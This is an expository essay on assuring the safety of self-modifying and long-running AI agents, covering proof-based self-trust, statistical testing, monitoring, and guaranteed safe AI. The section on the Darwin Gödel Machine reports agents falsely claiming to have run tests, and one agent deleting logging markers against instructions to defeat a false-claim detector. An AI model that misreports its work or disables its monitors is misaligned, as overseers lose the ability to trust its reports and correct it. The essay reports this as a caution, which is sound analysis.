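An agent can prove that a theory weaker than its own is reliable. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and cannot approve another successor by this method.

Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfying, but it may be good enough for a fixed horizon. The company could start at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ and install a new version every day for more than 2,700 years. The versions would lose little of practical value, since every theory in the chain contains ZFC. However, this approach requires a stronger assumption at the start, because someone has to believe T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀.

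For an unbounded horizon, the chain must never reach a bottom. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes one that doesn't, from joint work with Paul Christiano. Mathematicians can encode every proof as a number. Define

Tₙ = PA + "if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent"

For any particular n, a computer can check whether n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, no n does, so each theory proves that the next one is consistent.

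It remains to show that the theories are consistent themselves:

1. Suppose ZFC were inconsistent, and let N be the first number that encodes a contradiction. The extra axiom of T_N would then be empty, so T_N would just be PA. T_N₋₁ would be PA plus "PA is consistent", and so on up to T₀. ZFC proves all these theories consistent.
2. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
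3. If T₀ really were inconsistent, ZFC could verify the contradiction and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent.
4. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories follow, because each one's consistency is a theorem of the one before.

Consistency is much weaker than truth, but it is enough for safety. Suppose a consistent theory proves "the agent never overspends" and the agent overspends at some step. A finite calculation would show the overspend, and the theory could reproduce that calculation, contradicting its own theorem. The same argument works for any requirement that a finite search can refute, so agents using the chain can approve successors forever. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", as long as the world is computable. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximise total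 reward, provided that later rewards count for less and less.

Each generation can approve the next, but PA cannot prove that this will continue. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, cite a theorem of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay that no chain of consistent theories listed by a program avoids this. They also report how much each theory in an endless chain can establish about the next:

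| What each theory proves about the next | Example of a claim it can then accept from the next | Can a program list an endless chain? |
|---|---|---|
| It is consistent. | The total never exceeds 1,000. | Yes |
| It is 1-consistent. | Every valid order is eventually placed. | Yes |
| It is 2-consistent. | From some point on, the agent makes no more mistakes. | No |

A theory is 1-consistent if every "for each order there is a time" claim it proves is true, and 2-consistent if this also holds for claims with one more layer, including "there is a time after which". The answer "no" applies to chains in which every theory is actually 2-consistent. Endless chains of this kind exist under some more complicated definitions, but no program could list them. A particular claim that mistakes will stop may still have a direct proof. The theorem excludes an endless series of versions that each accept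 every such claim from the next.

### Putting a task off forever

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an endless chain of theories, each of which proves that everything the next one proves is true. Fallenstein notes that these theories are consistent but unsound, meaning some of their theorems are false. Agents that rely on them can fail without taking a forbidden action.

Suppose the purchasing agent must order a spare part but has no deadline. Each day it either places the order or leaves it to the next day's version, which has the same code. On the first day, it reasons that if it waits, tomorrow's version will either place the order or have a proof that a later version will. It assumes that anything that version proves is true, so it concludes that the part will be ordered either way and that it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so no version ever orders the part.

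Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*. It is a failure of liveness, so no one can detect it from a log, however long. An agent that uses plain ZFC avoids the paradox. It can't prove that its successor's proofs are true, so it finds no justification for waiting and places the order. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the Löbian obstacle must not reintroduce the paradox. The paradox also affects a system by Christiano and others that uses probabilities instead of proofs, so it isn't limited to formal logic.

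A comment on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* traces the mistake to an induction with no base case. An invariant proof starts from step 0 and works forwards. Here each day's conclusion depends on the next day's, and no day's conclusion is proved independently. The ranking functions used in ordinary liveness proofs supply the missing base case. If each delay uses up one of 30 permitted postponements, some version has to place the order by day 31. The company can impose this limit by adding a deadline.

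A chain of 1-consistent theories avoids the paradox even without a deadline. Suppose every version had a proof that a later version would place the order. Because the theories are 1-consistent, these conclusions would be true, so some later version would place it. But that version would also have a proof, and would therefore wait. So at least one version must fail to find a proof and place the order itself, although this argument gives no limit on how long that takes.

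*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* lists two schemes that avoid both the obstacle and the paradox. The "consistency waterfall" modifies an earlier chain of theories, and "parametric polymorphism" uses the fact that an agent and its successor act at different times. Neither is regarded as the final answer, partly because an agent might need to trust its own reasoning in the more ordinary way that people do, and not only the theory its successor uses.

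### Probabilities in place of proofs

People rely on their own future judgement without proving it correct. *Logical Induction* (2016) offers a mathematical model of this reliance. A *logical inductor* gives a probability to every mathematical statement, including statements about long computations and about itself, and revises these probabilities day by day.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains logical induction with a stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Roughly, the market is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Any pattern that such a strategy could exploit forever must therefore disappear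 from the prices. As a result, a logical inductor often learns to predict a theorem long before anyone proves it.

The model includes a form of self-trust. Once it has been running long enough, a logical inductor assigns a statement a probability of at least about 90% today, given that its own probability for that statement will be above 90% on some later day. This resembles step 2 of the blocked argument, but Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the logical inductor uses a probability instead of a certainty.

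If an inductor learns from proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), its probability that no PA proof under a certain length reaches a contradiction approaches 1, even if that length limit grows very quickly from day to day. But its probability that no PA proof of any length reaches a contradiction never approaches 1.

The theorems describe the long run and give no date by which the probabilities become reliable, which is a serious weakness for a company deciding whether to install an update. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. Each approval leaves some chance of error, and those chances add up over an endless series, as they do for a gate. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, recent work that uses logical inductors, finds that an agent's error about what its future self will choose carries over in full to its decision about modifying itself. The error has to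 shrink to zero as the agent learns, and the result doesn't guarantee that it will.

### A checker that stays outside

The Löbian obstacle arises because the system has to establish that its own theory is sound. People could make that judgment instead. Suppose they choose a permanent proof checker and require every version of the system to meet two conditions: it makes payments only through the guard, and it installs a new version only after the checker accepts a proof that the new version meets both conditions.

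The argument for safety is then an ordinary induction. The first version meets the requirements. If one version meets them and the checker's theory is sound, the next version meets them too. No version has to prove that the theory is sound, because the people who chose the checker have already accepted that it is. Every version can use the same theory, so the number of versions has no limit.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) argues that this approach has become practical because proof checkers now work at scale and language models can write both the changes and the proofs. The models need not be reliable, because the checker rejects bad proofs. Amin built an example in which a program can change the interpreter that runs it, including the rule for applying functions. Each change needs a proof, checked in Lean, that it adds to the interpreter's existing behaviour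 without altering it. One accepted change lets numbers be used as functions, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. The checker rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no valid proof exists.

This answers the Löbian obstacle well for requirements that people can write down and prove, but recognising fraud isn't one of them. A company that wants to know whether a successor will make better decisions still has to judge reasoning it can't predict.

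Replacing the checker is also difficult in some cases. A system can prove that a faster checker accepts nothing the old one would reject, because the proof only compares two programs and doesn't require the theory to be true. But if the new checker uses a stronger theory, the old theory can't prove the new one sound, and people have to decide again what to believe. In Amin's design, a program can change the acceptance rules at one level with the approval of the level above, but the proof kernel must still be trusted. Amin leaves open which combinations of system and gate can never work together.

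### Tests in place of proofs

Gödel machines remained theoretical for two decades. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible version became possible only with capable language-model agents, and only by dropping the requirement for proofs. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, describes such a system for coding agents.

The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round it selects some of them as parents, and each parent modifies its own code to produce a child. The system then scores the children on programming benchmarks and discards any that no longer work or can no longer edit code. The others join the archive, even if they score lower than their parents, because a poor agent may have excellent descendants. The language model that powers the agents doesn't change, and neither does the procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

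After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The improvements included better tools for editing files, and generating several solutions and choosing among them.

These results show that tests can find improvements that nobody could have proved in advance. They are no evidence that the changes preserve a safety property, and one experiment gave a reason to worry. The agents sometimes claimed to have run tests that they had never run, so Zhang and colleagues set the system to reduce such false claims. To detect them, the researchers used markers that the code logged whenever an agent used a tool. One agent achieved a perfect score without solving the problem. It removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector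 could no longer find the false claims. A detector that the agent couldn't edit would have prevented this particular trick.

Later systems have extended the design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs. This is an empirical substitute for Schmidhuber's requirement that a change be good for all later changes, but the system can measure only descendants that already exist. The same survey covers Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task, so there is less chance to test a change before it takes effect. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes agents that share experience as they improve.

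Hyperagents, a 2026 system, lets an agent edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, as Schmidhuber's original design did. Schmidhuber required a proof before any such edit. Without a proof, an agent that edits this procedure may also weaken the checks on later versions.

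## How much can testing and operating experience establish?

A company that can't prove its agent meets a requirement can still count the agent's failures, both in tests before deployment and in operation afterwards. If nothing goes wrong for long enough, people start to trust the agent. Statistics limits how far into the future a good record can justify that trust.

### The rule of three

Suppose the company tests its email filter on 3,000 messages that contain bank details, and the filter catches all of them. A filter that misses a share p of such messages would catch all 3,000 with probability (1 − p)^3,000. This probability is about 5% when p is one in 1,000, and lower when p is higher. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the filter misses at most one in 1,000 such messages.

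If n trials produce no failures, we can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures is about e^(−3), or 5%. This is the *rule of three*. It assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the failure rate stays the same.

Critical aircraft systems are commonly required to fail at most once in a billion hours. Under the rule, testing to that standard requires three billion hours of failure-free running, or about 340,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, it would still take about 340 years.

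Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Testing is more practical for software that acts rarely and can be tested quickly. By their formula, a program that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, needs only 16 months of testing. A purchasing agent may place few orders, but it is slow to test because each order takes many calls to a language model, and someone then has to judge whether the agent bought the right thing.

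Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, analysed test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Common faults show up early and engineers remove them, so the remaining ones are rare and slow to find.

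A fix can also introduce a new fault, and gaining confidence through testing that it hasn't requires another long run without failures. This problem is larger for a company that replaces its agent's model every few months, because most of its operating record comes from earlier versions of the system.

### How far ahead a clean record reaches

The rule of three bounds the failure rate, but the company also wants to know the chance that the next m runs will go well. Bayesian statistics starts from a *prior*, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate before any testing, and revises it as results come in. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, the chance of m more clean runs after n clean ones is

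∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. After 10,000 clean runs, the chance of another 10,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is 1%. As m grows, the chance falls to zero. Littlewood and Strigini derive the same pattern for running time. With no other information, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000.

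The zero probability of never failing comes from the uniform prior, not from the clean runs. The prior gives no probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, and evidence can't raise a probability that starts at zero. With any other constant rate, the system is certain to fail eventually.

Suppose the assessor instead gives a 10% probability to the system being *perfect*, with a failure rate of exactly zero, and spreads the other 90% evenly over all rates. A perfect system always passes 10,000 runs. An imperfect one, averaged over this spread, passes them all with probability 1/10,001. After 10,000 clean runs, the probability of perfection is therefore

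0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10,001) ≈ 99.9%

which is also the chance that the system never fails.

Most of this apparently permanent assurance comes from the even spread rather than the modest test. A system that fails once in a billion runs would almost certainly pass the test too. The even spread makes such systems extremely unlikely before any testing, and the assessor may have no evidence for that.

### Assuming the worst prior

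*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids such hidden assumptions. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "at least a 10% chance of perfection". The method finds the lowest chance of future success under any prior consistent with those beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives general formulas for this worst case. All four rows of the table start from 10,000 runs without failure, and the last two apply the paper's formula for such a record.

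| Belief before testing | 10,000 more clean runs | 100,000 more | 1 million more | Never fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| 10% perfect, the rest spread evenly | 99.96% | 99.92% | 99.91% | 99.91% |
| 10% perfect, worst case for the rest | 48% | 16% | 11% | 10% |
| 95% perfect, worst case for the rest | 98.7% | 96.4% | 95.3% | 95% |

In the worst case, the chance that a system never fails equals the assessor's prior probability that it is perfect. More testing doesn't raise this chance, because an imperfect system's failure rate may be too low for the tests to detect. Testing can raise it if the assessor knows that any fault would cause failures fairly often. For example, if an imperfect system would fail at least once in 1,000 runs on average, a 10% prior probability of perfection rises to 99.96% after 10,000 runs without a failure.

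The initial confidence in perfection has to come from something other than the tests, and a proof is a good source. The guard can overspend only if its proof contains an error or the real machine differs from the one the proof describes. The company's confidence that neither is true is its prior for perfection. Tests can reveal faults that the proof can't exclude. For example, if the machine performs the check and the update separately, thousands of simultaneous requests would probably expose the fault. The proof covers rare combinations of requests that no test would happen to include.

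*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that conventional safety engineering works in much the same way. If careful design and analysis justify 95% confidence that a system has no dangerous faults, then n hours without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely. The makers can repeat this step, which is called *bootstrapping*. Suppose they need assurance for 100,000 hours of operation in the first year, when few copies are in service. They test for 10,000 hours. If the first year passes without failure, it supports a longer period with more copies. The makers can keep extending the period as long as nothing fails, though users bear the risk that something will.

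It is hard to justify 95% confidence that a development method will succeed. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, with no other information, a method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses will succeed again with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 95% would take 18 successes, and if success means that the product never fails, nobody can confirm even one. They also distinguish errors in a proof, which better tools can reduce, from mismatches between the formal description and the real product, which formal methods don't remove. More recently, Strigini (2025) observed in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents often turn out to be wrong.

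The initial confidence also depends on a near-complete understanding of how a component works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine-learned components. The method may therefore not apply to the agent's ability to recognise fraud, but the guard is simple enough for it.

Another weakness is that these calculations assume the runs are independent. An agent that handles 1,000 nearly identical orders hasn't passed 1,000 separate tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that, when the initial evidence is weak and runs may be correlated, more clean runs can lower a cautious assessor's confidence. One would also expect a long clean streak from a system whose successes and failures both come in long streaks.

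### Forecasting failures that tests have not produced

The rule of three uses only whether each test passed. Because a language model samples its answers at random, researchers can also measure how close each test came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The most dangerous queries account for much of the risk, so the method extrapolates from them:

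1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries, such as the worst in 100,000.

For example, suppose the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁷ for the worst of 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ for the worst of 1,000. If the line holds, the exponent is multiplied by 6/7 with every tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then about one in 26,000 for the worst of 100,000 queries and about one in 240 for the worst of a billion.

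Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models from 2024, using automatically written queries about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all combinations of sample sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The team also varied the instructions that set up an assistant and forecast how likely the model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

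These forecasts are useful, but a factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a safety decision, and some errors were larger. The experiments also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries when old ones stop working. The longest extrapolation was a thousandfold, so an agent tested on 1,000 queries would exceed that range after its first million, which might take a day.

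The method can't support a permanent guarantee either, because the fitted line keeps rising with the number of queries. As that number grows without limit, the forecast probability of failure on the worst query approaches 1.

### Monitoring a record that keeps growing

Once the agent is in use, the company will check its record repeatedly, and ordinary statistical tests don't account for this. A 5% false alarm rate applies only to a single planned check. If the filter's miss rate is exactly at the permitted limit and the company recalculates a standard test after every email, the test will eventually raise a false alarm with probability 1.

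The rule of three doesn't have this problem as long as no failures have occurred. Its bound is wrong at some point only if the first failure comes after more than 3/p runs, which has about a 5% chance of happening no matter how often anyone checks the results.

Once failures appear, the company can keep a running score of the evidence against its own claim. Suppose it claims that the filter misses at most one in 1,000 emails with bank details, and an auditor later finds every miss. The score starts at 1. Each miss multiplies it by 3, and each catch multiplies it by 0.997/0.999, or about 0.998. If the chance of a miss never exceeds one in 1,000, the score can't rise on average, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The company can check the score after every email for as long as it likes and raise an alarm at 20. If the true miss rate is three in 1,000, the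 alarm typically comes within a few thousand emails.

Statisticians call such a score an *e-process*. The same idea produces *confidence sequences*, which give a range for the failure rate at each check, with, say, a 95% chance that every range contains the true value. These ranges are wider than ordinary confidence intervals, whose 95% guarantee covers only a single check.

A long good record makes this simple monitor slow to react. After 10,000 catches in a row, the score has fallen to about two billionths. If the miss rate then jumped to three in 1,000, the monitor would take about 18,000 more emails to raise the alarm. To react faster, the company could start a new score each month and divide the 5% among all the scores, so that each later score needs a higher threshold.

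The guarantee limits false alarms but does not limit failures, and the monitor detects a problem only after some failures have happened. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries, which could give a warning before the first failure.

### A fixed error rate on any sequence

The e-process tests an assumption about the failure rate. *Online conformal prediction* needs almost no assumptions, because it corrects itself after each error. Suppose the agent predicts that each order will arrive within q days, and the company wants about 10% of the predictions to be wrong. Deliveries never take more than 30 days, and each one arrives before the agent makes the next prediction. After a late delivery, the agent raises q by 0.9. After any other delivery, it lowers q by 0.1. (Gibbs and Candès proposed a rule of this kind in 2021.)

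The guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping:

1. If E of the first T deliveries are late, q has changed by 0.9E − 0.1(T − E), which equals E − 0.1T.
2. When q is above 30, no delivery can be late, so q falls. When q is below 0, every delivery is late, so q rises. If q starts between 0 and 30, it therefore always stays between −0.1 and 30.9.
3. So E − 0.1T is never more than 31 in either direction, and the share of late deliveries satisfies

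|E/T − 0.1| ≤ 31/T

After 10,000 orders, this share is between 9.69% and 10.31%, even if a hostile supplier sees each prediction before deciding when to deliver.

However, the rule guarantees nothing about any single order. The late 10% could include every urgent one. An agent could also meet the target with predictions that are useless to staff, such as 30 days for nine of every ten orders and 0 days for the tenth.

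Errors also continue for as long as the agent runs, because when deliveries keep arriving on time, q falls until one is late. The company could set the target to zero, so that q starts at 0, rises by one day after each late delivery and never falls. There would then be at most 30 errors, but only because the agent might end up predicting 30 days for every delivery. The method works well for scheduling, but it can't ensure that the agent never breaks a requirement.

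### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo's taxis, which have no human driver, had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026. In Waymo's published comparison with human drivers in the same areas, its taxis were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. Over that distance, this is about 180 crashes instead of 1,020, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

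The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, found a similar reduction over about 50 million miles up to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. The second figure ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

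Deaths are rarer, so the record provides much less evidence about them. Bloomfield and Rushby put the US rate at a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, which would mean about three in 271 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been in none, the rule of three would only give an upper bound of 11 per billion miles on their rate, close to the human average. Showing that they are 100 times safer than that average would take about 30 billion miles without a fatal accident. Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

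Its comparison also leaves out freeways, again because it has too few miles there. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, and the company paused freeway rides everywhere, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Similar incidents had occurred in May. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the department said the pattern had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps.

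None of this contradicts the 82% figure. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they wouldn't appear in a count of injury crashes even if that count covered freeways. The city record is still strong evidence about city streets, but it provides little evidence about situations that were rare or absent when Waymo collected it.

New conditions can greatly increase a system's error rate even if its software stays the same. Suppose a car wrongly enters half of the closed construction zones it meets. If it meets one every 100 million miles, a record of 271 million miles would probably contain one or two such errors. If the company then sends the car onto roads where it meets one every 10,000 miles, it will make the error about every 20,000 miles, which is 10,000 times as often as before.

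A fleet's miles are also less informative when its cars share a fault. Three cars running the same software may make the same mistake at the same closure, so they don't provide three independent tests. Waymo's totals are also hard to interpret because they combine all its past software releases. The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* states that its results apply only to the driverless vehicles it examined.

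The restriction will stay in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one in 1,000 closed construction zones, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without an error. Those encounters would have to be as varied as the ones its customers will meet, and Waymo might have to restart the count after a significant change to the software.

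## How long do the assumptions behind a proof stay true?

A correct proof stays valid, so the guard's budget proof will be as valid in fifty years as it is today. But it is about a mathematical model, and the company relies on a real machine. *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) points out that observations of the real world can refute the claim that the real system is secure, even though they can't refute a sound proof.

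Their examples include row-hammer attacks, in which a program accesses some rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Proofs about software usually assume that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it, so these attacks can defeat a guarantee even when its proof contains no errors. Suppose the guard has stored a total of 990 and an attacker flips one bit, changing the total to 478. The guard will then approve another 522 in payments, and the company will have spent 1,512.

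The guard's proof depends on at least five assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could stop being true |
|---|---|
| The specification says what people want. | The company starts buying abroad, and the guard adds yen to pounds. |
| The model covers the environment. | The bank introduces a fee that it deducts without asking the guard. |
| The hardware works. | A memory fault changes the stored total. |
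| Nobody bypasses the interface. | A member of staff gives the agent a company credit card. |
| The cryptography holds. | An attacker forges the guard's digital signature on a payment order. |

### The half-life of a guarantee

Suppose a proof depends on ten assumptions, and each has a 1% chance of lapsing in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are still true after t years is

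0.99^(10t)

If a proof rests on ten independent assumptions, each with a 1% chance of lapsing each year, the chance that all ten still hold is about 90% after one year, 50% after seven years and 13% after twenty. For a 90% chance that all ten last twenty years, each could have only about a one in 1,900 chance of lapsing each year.

One weak assumption can largely determine how long a proof's assumptions all stay true. If nine of ten assumptions each have a 0.1% chance of lapsing per year and the tenth has a 10% chance, the half-life is about six years. Eliminating the nine strong assumptions would add only six months.

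*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives a similar formula for single steps. If the probability that a model is wrong is at most ε at each of n steps, a system proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With a million steps a day and an ε of one in a billion, this bound falls to 50% in less than two years.

These figures measure how long the proof applies, which may be shorter than the time the system stays safe. For example, giving an agent a company credit card could break one of the proof's assumptions, but the agent might never use the card.

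A yearly rate also doesn't suit an assumption that was false from the start. Modern processors guess which instructions will come next and carry them out early. Spectre, an attack published in January 2018, exploits the traces that wrong guesses leave in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of a program that checks whether a position lies inside a list before reading it. Under a plausible model, the program can affect only certain parts of the cache. On a real processor, a wrong guess can read past the end of the list and affect other parts. Processors had behaved this way for years before people learned in 2018 that the assumption was false.

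### Where verified software has failed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers and has to keep those copies consistent. The team found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one. |
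| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report that an incorrect program had passed. |
| Specifications and tests of them | 2 | A specification didn't require the system to carry out a repeated request only once. |
| The verified protocols | 0 | None |

The team searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement. Mature systems without proofs have many such errors, so the proofs seem to have worked well for the parts they covered. IronFleet, the system with the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its connecting code.

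IronFleet's specification omitted repeated requests. Its program handled them correctly, but it still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this protection. The developers replied that they had known about the omission. In a payment system, the same gap could let a company pay twice for one order.

Three of the bugs would matter especially in a long deployment. They appeared when one server fell behind the others and had to catch up. The first crashed a server after a gap of about 200 requests, and the second stopped replies to customers after about 2,500. After both were fixed, a gap of more than 500,000 requests, which a short trial would never reach, used up a reserved area of memory and caused another crash. The code that failed this time was in the verified part of the system, but the proof didn't cover memory use.

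The study covered only three research prototypes and excluded faults in operating systems and hardware, so its proportions may not apply elsewhere.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. These include the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code (for one type of processor) and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The proofs also assume that the hardware works and that no device overwrites the kernel's memory directly. The proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the hardware model covers every channel through which information could escape, which the developers know is false because, for example, it omits timing. The proof is still useful because it rules out leaks through the channels in the model and shows engineers where else to look.

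### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI systems to state their assumptions explicitly. Their approach, which they call *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification in the world model. It may produce a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

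The specification for the budget is "total ≤ 1,000", and the world model needs to include only the guard's rule and the fact that every payment passes through the guard. A proof that "no purchase ever harms anyone" would need a world model that covers heaters, wiring and people.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that nobody can predict people exactly. They suggest that the model allow a range of behaviour for each person and that the verifier check everything in that range. The guard's proof treats the agent the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least lets people inspect those beliefs.

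Andrew Dickson objects that the most serious threats involve human bodies, minds and societies, which nobody can model well enough. Predicting whether a new virus is harmful, for instance, might require simulating a whole human body, using data on its initial state that nobody can collect. Dickson also doubts that AI will help much with such models before it is dangerous. Even with a perfect proof about a machine, a buyer would struggle to confirm that the proof describes the machine they have.

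In reply to a similar criticism, Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, says that a DNA synthesis machine wouldn't need to predict harm. A biosafety board could approve a list of sequences, and a gatekeeper would block everything else. This is a good answer, though a proof that the machine keeps to the list wouldn't show that every sequence on it is safe. Martinez Suñe adds that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm.

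Nora Ammann, another co-author, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model has to be sound but needn't be exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will be below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature, and it may not need complete data about the starting conditions.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, complains that supporters point to closed, well-understood settings to argue that the approach is feasible, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees to argue that it is important. Another commenter asks how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology.

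A model that allows people to do anything is easy to make sound, but the more a model allows, the less anyone can prove with it. For example, if suppliers in the model can do anything, including commit fraud, nobody can prove that the agent's purchases will turn out well. The budget proof avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what suppliers do. The replies to Dickson work for requirements that a gatekeeper can enforce at a boundary, but Hatfield-Dodds's objection still stands for requirements that depend on how people respond.

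The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, supports this work through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally planned to fund specialised AI systems that could use its modelling and proof tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that it dropped this plan because Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

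Ammann now runs the programme and set out its revised plan of May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI*. The plan moves the £18 million meant for those systems into the tools themselves. It also drops the earlier focus on an international agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers, because such an agreement is now less likely to be reached in time. The first application is cybersecurity, where verified components, including seL4, have already withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a manned helicopter. The programme will finish at the end of 2027.

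### Assuring the whole system

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that too much effort goes into making AI models trustworthy and too little into using untrustworthy models safely. A language model has huge numbers of faults, each of them rare, so training can't remove them all. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend treating the model as an untrusted component, checking it from outside and adding further layers of protection so that no single failure causes an accident. Engineers can also identify specific harms more easily once they know what the system is for.

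The purchasing agent's design already follows this advice for the budget. For other requirements, the outside check may need AI too. For example, a program that guards a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using a different AI system for the check, but the benefit depends on how often the two systems fail together. Suppose two filters each miss one in 1,000 emails with bank details. If their misses are independent, one such email in a million gets past both. If the second filter misses 10% of the emails that the first one misses, one in 10,000 gets past both.

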